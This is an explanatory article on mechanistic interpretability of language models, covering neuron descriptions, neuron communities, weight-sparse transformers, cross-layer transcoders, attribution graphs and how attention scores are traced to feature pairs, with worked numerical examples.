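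In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The tools and the standard of judgement have changed in this comparison too.

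Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supply more direct tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every forward pass, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined and tested what the descriptions could predict:

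- Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron, when the neuron was strongly active.
- The descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the strongest of these tests because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. Random text is an easy contrast, since even a description as vague as "places in the United States" would separate passages that activate a Colorado neuron from most of it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

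Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which concerns a different objection. A neuron's meaning could still change from one prompt to another, but the finding is encouraging for circuit tracing because a graph for a single prompt only needs each node to have one meaning on that prompt.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is a co-author of the transcoder paper, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and thinks several of its examples are still polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026) gives similar examples from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. One neuron responds to web styling and to conversational prose. Another responds to mathematical notation and to everyday prose,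 yet its description scored 0.93 in an automated test, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. These neurons were chosen as illustrations, so they are little evidence of how common the problem is.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) followed up the sparsity result by measuring how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they had no separate experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

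| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it intact. When that expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, more than twice the share in the original result. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them.

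### From described neurons to an understood circuit

Even a perfect description of every neuron would not explain how 286,000 of them produce a prediction. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda has made a version of this point with the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could have a quite different and dangerous role when active together with a neuron for socks. The description "pointed objects" would be correct but would not reveal that role.

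The subject–verb circuits have the same problem on a smaller scale. About 200 neurons were enough when Arora and colleagues tested nodes alone, but their tests of edges used about 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the behaviour. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups without choosing a task first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and used gradients to find the most influential neurons for each prediction. They linked neurons that were influential together unusually often, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into "communities". They tested each community on new prompts. A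 community passed if removing its neurons changed the prediction substantially and if keeping them while removing almost all other neurons in the same layers left the prediction nearly unchanged.

One community consists of six neurons in six layers and, after the word "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Those layers have 86,016 neurons in total. Removing all of them except the six and four others changed the prediction by 0.053. The four others are among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of all prompts.

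The same short description fits the whole community, but it doesn't show how the six neurons work together. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing them on 100 prompts. The neuron in layer 14 produced most of the community's effect when it was the only one kept. Yet removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others compensated. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raises the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So two groups that look alike as lists of described neurons can have very different circuits.

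Communities of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Accounting for one layer is far from explaining a whole prediction, and only 3.3% of prompts had a community that covered 12 or more layers. The method uses only the last token of each prompt, so it misses groups that work across positions and may understate these shares. Shafran, Geiger and Geva's *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* also treats groups of neurons as a possible unit, as a source of features that could replace SAE features.

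### Training models with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model to have simpler circuits from the start, for example by limiting how many neurons can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only its largest neuron activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and used them to pick out the texts that activated each neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is 43% better than its score for an ordinary model with the same loss, which works out at about 61%. The ordinary model's neurons were therefore hard to describe, at least with this method.

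Even with sparse activations, each neuron is still connected to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the model's connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many places.

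Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the model's loss on the task below a target when every node outside the circuit was replaced with its mean activation. The nodes were single neurons and single channels. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in models with ordinary, dense weights and a similar loss on the training code. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

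The whole circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation on double marks and a negative one on single marks.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

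Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects a nested list when the average is above a threshold. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct for the full model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict how the model would fail on prompts they had not used to find the circuit.

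They interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks that looked simple. They could interpret only part of the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. Some nodes in the harder tasks still had several roles.

At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting text, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

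They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

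## How is an attribution graph built?

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are transcoder features, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP blocks with a new kind of transcoder, correct the resulting model so that it matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, compute the edges, and prune the graph. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

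### Cross-layer transcoders

A researcher can train a separate transcoder for each MLP block, but the resulting graphs tend to contain repeated features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. This is probably because the residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer, so new information outweighs old information unless later layers amplify the old, and per-layer transcoders represent each amplification as another feature.

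A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge these copies. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers, using a separate decoder vector for each output layer. In the Copenhagen example, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream that MLP block $\ell$ reads and $y^\ell$ for the block's output. The CLT's feature activations at that layer are

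$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The CLT's estimate of the block's output adds up what features in this layer and all earlier ones write there:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

All layers train together, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

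$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

The first loss penalises errors in the estimated outputs. In the second, $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, so its norm times the activation measures how much the feature writes in total. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the SAE penalty in the previous section, which keeps growing with the activation.

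The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error averaged 11.5%. For Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### The replacement model

A replacement model uses the CLT in place of every MLP block, while attention runs as usual. At each block, the CLT computes its feature activations from the current residual stream, and its estimate $\hat{y}^\ell$ replaces the block's output.

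This is a severe test of a CLT, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the features must then work on activations unlike those in training. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is not a match rate for ordinary text.

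### The local replacement model

A model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original one. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Substitute the CLT for the MLP blocks, as before.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix all attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from that run.
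3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate.

On this prompt, every MLP output, residual stream value and logit now equals the original model's. The error terms guarantee this, so the match would hold even for a CLT with random weights. A later section covers mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the two models also respond alike when a researcher changes something.

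Parts of the model are frozen so that a feature's preactivation (its value before JumpReLU) is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. The activation itself is not linear, because JumpReLU applies a threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 2 from one source and −0.5 from another. Its preactivation and activation are both 1.5. Removing the first source lowers the preactivation by 2, to −0.5, but lowers the activation by only 1.5, to zero.

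### Nodes and edge weights

The graph has four kinds of node.

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | An active CLT feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one position, that the CLT missed | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of a likely next token | Yes | No |

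Ameisen and colleagues include enough output nodes to cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten. In the cases they studied, one or two were enough.

The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ follows from how the local replacement model carries information:

1. Feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a decoder vector $d_s^\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ it writes to. It adds $a_s d_s^\ell$ to the residual stream at each layer from its own, $\ell_s$, up to the one before $t$'s layer, $\ell_t$. Anything it writes later comes too late for $t$ to read.
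2. The frozen model carries each of these vectors to the place where $t$ reads. A vector can stay in the residual stream, or it can pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies it by a fixed attention weight and by the head's OV matrix. Adding up all the routes gives one matrix, $J_\ell$. This is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, computed with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors held constant.
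3. Feature $t$ takes the dot product of what arrives with its encoder vector $e_t$.

The edge weight is therefore

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^\top J_\ell\, d_s^\ell$$

Suppose $s$ and $t$ are at the same position, and $s$ has an activation of 4 and writes to two layers before $t$ reads. If the dot products for the two layers are 0.3 and 0.2, and no attention head contributes, the edge weight is 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2. If $t$ is at a later token, only attention can carry the information. Suppose the only route is through one head with an attention weight of 0.5, and the dot product after the OV matrix is 0.6. The edge weight is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

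An error node's edge has the same form, with the error vector in place of $a_s d_s^\ell$, and so does a token's edge, with its embedding. Together the edges into $t$ account for its whole preactivation $h_t$, apart from any constant bias $b_t$:

$$h_t = \sum_s w_{s \to t} + b_t$$

JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged, so for an active feature this sum is also its activation.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that one backward pass from a target node gives all the edges into it, which is faster than computing each edge separately. The pass starts from $e_t$ and stops at the frozen parts. The researcher takes the dot product of the resulting gradient with each earlier active feature's decoder vector and multiplies it by that feature's activation. The whole graph needs one backward pass for each feature and output node. On long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues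 save time by working backwards from the output and computing the edges into the most influential nodes first.

### Influence and pruning

An edge weight measures only a direct effect, but many important features affect the output through other features. To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues therefore estimate each node's influence along all paths to the output. In a small example graph, an output node receives 3 from feature F2 and −1 from an error node. F2 receives 2 from F1 and −2 from F3, and its bias of 1 keeps it active.

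1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value. The output now receives 3 and 1, and F2 receives 2 and 2.
2. Divide by the total for each receiving node, so that its inputs become shares. The output gets 0.75 from F2 and 0.25 from the error node, and F2 gets 0.5 each from F1 and F3.
3. Multiply the shares along each path to the output, and add up the paths. F1 has one path, through F2, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. F3 has the same influence.

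For a full graph, put the shares in a matrix $A$ with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. $A$ then covers paths of one step, $A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The output node's row of $B$ lists the influence of every other node on it. If there are several output nodes, the researcher averages their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

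Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative paths from cancelling in the ranking, but discards each effect's direction. F1 raises the logit and F3 lowers it, yet they have the same influence. Removing F1 would switch F2 off, and removing F3 would triple F2's activation. Removing both would change nothing, because their contributions cancel and the bias alone keeps F2 at 1.

To prune the graph, the researcher first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined share of the total influence is at most 80%. The researcher then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the edges that account for 98% of the total score. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, uses the same thresholds by default. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, pruning typically cut the number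 of nodes tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold.

In the small graph, the influences add up to 1.75. F2 and F1 account for 64% of this, and adding F3 would raise the share to 86%, so the rule keeps only one of the tied features, F1 or F3. If it keeps F1, the pruned graph will show F1 activating F2, with no sign that F3 cancelled the effect.

### How much of the computation does a graph cover?

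Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The graph completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, weighting each receiving node by its influence. The graph replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens through features alone.

To compute both for the small graph, suppose that F1's input comes entirely from tokens, while half of F3's comes from a second error node. The output node has a weight of 1:

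$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 1 + 0.375 \times 1 + 0.375 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.375} = 0.825$$

The replacement score is only 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.56, because it excludes any path that contains an error node. The completeness score gives such paths partial credit.

After pruning, the nodes that the researcher removed count as errors too. Ameisen and colleagues give these results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

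| Node threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17, and cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by another 0.12. There is no obvious place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their default as an arbitrary choice that keeps graphs readable.

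Scores from different tools may not be comparable. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. On Neuronpedia, a website where users can build and edit graphs, scores with the same names credit only the features that the user has put into groups, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A low score there may only mean that the user has grouped few features.

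### CLTs, per-layer transcoders and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons on the 18-layer model. For the neurons, they set every activation below a cutoff to zero, since strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones.

The comparison covered reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated tests of interpretability. In one test, Claude was given texts that strongly activated each of two features and had to match a new text to one of the features. In the other, it was given two similar prompts and had to guess which one had activated a feature. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on every measure, and both did much better than the thresholded neurons. Graph completeness and replacement scores, averaged over a set of prompts, improved most with the switch from per-layer transcoders to CLTs.

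The exact scores that they give for graphs come from single examples:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | An analogy about capitals |
| Graph completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | A phrase that ends in "telephone" |
| Graph replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | The same phrase |

The path length is an average over the paths within one graph, not over prompts. Shorter paths may explain why the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are almost equal. If 80% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, a two-step path retains 64% of the influence and a four-step path only 41%.

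Shorter paths can also leave out steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The CLT graph omits this, so it is less accurate if the original model works that way. A later section covers evidence that CLTs can skip steps. CLTs also have more parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about as good on others.

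The result for neurons is weaker than it looks. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits, but they kept the selected neurons at their exact values and tested them on narrow tasks, whereas thresholding removes every weak activation in the model, on any text. A neuron graph also doesn't require thresholding. If it includes all the neurons, it reproduces the MLP outputs exactly and needs no error nodes, though it has far more nodes to prune. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expect graphs of raw neurons to be useful.

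### From features to supernodes

Many of the nodes that remain after pruning play the same role as other nodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in a different form or context. They matter on this prompt because the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore treat the three features as one node, called a supernode.

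The simplified graph has three main paths. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter at the right place in the acronym, and these activate features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention can't explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this, as the next section describes.

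The full graph is much more complicated than the simplified one. For example, one feature that promotes "DA" has more than 30 listed inputs. The strongest three are a feature for "digital" (0.098), a feature for "analyses" (0.083) and an error node (0.071), so no single input explains why the feature is active.

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried worked for all their cases. A supernode can include features with several meanings. For example, in a graph for a question about sport, the Michael Jordan supernode contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

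A larger CLT reduces the errors but makes the grouping harder, because its features are more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. In a CLT with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the CLT with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. Such specific features also make it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, since their graphs may contain different features for the same concept.

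### What error nodes and inactive features can hide

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. This does little harm if the features still show a complete path, as in the "DAG" graph, but it is a serious problem when the errors occur at the step the researcher wants to explain.

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Haiku refused, and the graph contained features related to refusal at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what in the request had activated those features. The text was unlike most of the CLT's training data, which probably explains the errors. Attribution graphs are therefore likely to be least informative on unusual prompts, including many attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

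A high completeness score does not rule this out, because the score is an average over the whole graph. The missing 10% of inputs could be spread thinly over every node or concentrated on the one node that matters.

An attribution graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. This suppression may be why the model answers, but the graph doesn't show it because the suppressed features have zero activation. A researcher who suspects such a mechanism can add the inactive features to the graph, or compare the prompt with a similar one on which they are active. Searching for them without a hypothesis is much harder, since almost all of the CLT's millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

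### Weights that hold across prompts

Part of each edge doesn't depend on the prompt. As with ordinary transcoders, two features at the same position have a fixed weight between them, apart from any route through attention. For a CLT, this virtual weight combines all the decoder vectors that $s$ writes before $t$ reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^\ell\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Frozen normalisation rescales this weight on each prompt. In principle, a table of these global weights would describe how features interact on all inputs, except for interactions through attention.

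Many of the largest weights connect features with no apparent relation. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature that promotes the names of games had some of its strongest connections to features for peptides, car design and base64, a way of encoding data as text.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trace such connections to superposition, where features' directions overlap and the weights between unrelated features therefore can't all be zero. They trained two small networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the others varied independently, as noise would.

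A spurious weight between two features has no effect if the features are never active together. Attribution graphs include only active features, so they leave these pairs out. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. If both features are active, a spurious weight between them still appears as an edge.

To filter global weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each one by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. For a source $i$ and a target $j$, with averages taken over many tokens:

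$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the weight between two features by the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. If two features have a weight of 2 but are never active together, the result is zero. If they have a weight of 0.1 and the source's weighted average activation is 5, the result is 0.5. With this correction, the game feature's strongest connections included billiards, sudoku, bingo and ultimate frisbee.

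The TWERA correction also introduces distortions. Some tiny weights become important only because their features are often active together. TWERA also removes important connections in which one feature reliably switches another off, because the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at features active on two-digit addition problems, where most of the weights between features were interpretable.

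*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests the idea in a one-layer transformer trained on text, which is small enough to measure how individual weights affect the loss. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token before the final "E" is "IN". The largest weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude, so a weight's size is not a reliable guide to whether it helps.

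When the researchers removed the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss). Removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The transformer has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, and the helpful ones alone still outnumber the parameters.

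## How can a trace explain where attention looks?

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended to one position and not another. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit. So the graph shows only that the name appeared earlier, not why the model attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad".

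The other example is the question "In what year did World War II end?", with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph shows only that the model copied "B" from the list. It leaves out the interesting step, in which the model selected that option by attending to it. A trace of the answer in either example therefore has to cover the QK circuit, the half of each attention head that sets the attention pattern.

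### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

Before the softmax, a head has a score for each pair of positions. The score is the dot product of a query vector, from the position that reads, and a key vector, from the position it may read:

$$s = q \cdot k = (W_Q\, x_{\text{query}}) \cdot (W_K\, x_{\text{key}})$$

Kamath and colleagues used SAEs to write both residual stream vectors as sums of features. If feature $m$ at the query position has activation $a_m$ and direction $v_m$, and feature $n$ at the key position has activation $a_n$ and direction $v_n$, the score becomes

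$$s = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a_n\, (W_Q v_m) \cdot (W_K v_n) \; + \; \text{terms that involve a bias or an SAE error}$$

Each term in the double sum is the QK attribution of one pair of features. A positive term raises the score and a negative term lowers it. Suppose that two features are active at the second "Aunt" and two at "Sally". In this made-up example, the activations are in brackets, and the last number in each product is the pair's fixed weight in the head:

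| Query feature | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | Key feature "first name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 |
| "sad" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2 |

The score is 3.8, and most of it comes from "Aunt" paired with "name of an aunt or uncle".

If 200 features are active at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions, which makes 8.4 million terms per head. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest, which works only if a few pairs dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives an encouraging example, in which one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other pair active at the same two positions.

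### Assigning heads to edges

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. In a graph of transcoder features, an edge between distant layers combines the effects of every route through the heads in between. With ten heads per layer and five layers in between, there are $11^5 = 161{,}051$ routes, since at each layer a route can use one of the ten heads or skip them all. Routes through other token positions would add many more.

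Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each route then passes through at most one head. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the contribution of head $h$ to the edge, called its head loading, is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention that $t$'s position pays to $s$'s position. Suppose the activations are 4 and 2, and the term in brackets is 0.5 for each of two heads. If the heads' attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, their loadings are 3.6 and 0.4, so the first head carries 90% of the attention part of the edge. The researcher then reads that head's QK attributions for the same two positions.

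The drawback is that edges through MLP blocks lose the linearity they have with transcoders, so they may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs with separate features for attention layers. In both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

### Induction, opposites and yes-or-no questions

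For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered both steps of induction. In the first step, previous-token heads at "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because "first name" features in the query match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." in the key. In the second step, heads at the later "Aunt" attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

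Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by steering, which means multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen factor or adding its direction to the residual stream. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the keys of the heads with high loadings. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to steer 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, and they suspect they needed that many because of self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. Their evidence for the first step comes only from attributions.

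A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" showed that one attention score can combine separate matches. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other, but the two kinds of feature interacted little. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for viewing attention heads, found that some heads perform induction on more abstract properties. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound in the query matches a feature for a line break after that sound in the key. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy a word.

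Kamath and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict "petit" ("small") or a synonym. Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads ("concordance heads") attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others ("discordance heads") do so when they clash. In the question about yellow, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and changed the answer to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the more expected method, in which the model would retrieve the right colour and compare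 it with the one in the question.

The same heads distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. A feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with "5" and "6" in opposite directions. For this example, Kamath and colleagues report attention patterns and attributions but no intervention.

### Multiple choice

In the World War II question, the correct option is B, 1945. The attention heads that copy "B" have keys that respond to a "correct answer" feature on that option's tokens. Part of this attention comes from a constant bias in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens this tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and the model's answer changed as they expected.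 They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

QK attributions can also show what keeps a head from attending to a position. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-option questions that Haiku answered correctly. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model had usually still identified the answer, but the heads that normally select the right option no longer reliably attended to it.

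The attributions pointed to a query feature that is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative. It barely interacted with "correct answer" but interacted negatively with harmful-content features in the keys, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The second intervention is better evidence because it changes little besides where those heads attend.

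A "correct answer" feature can't explain every multiple-choice answer, however. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on prompts with the options before the question. A model can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question, yet some of the models did well. Nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer whether the options came before or after the question, which the post takes as evidence for a shared mechanism that does not depend on the feature. The post acknowledges that the same heads could be responding to different features in the two layouts. QK attributions could have tested this, but the post did not compute them.

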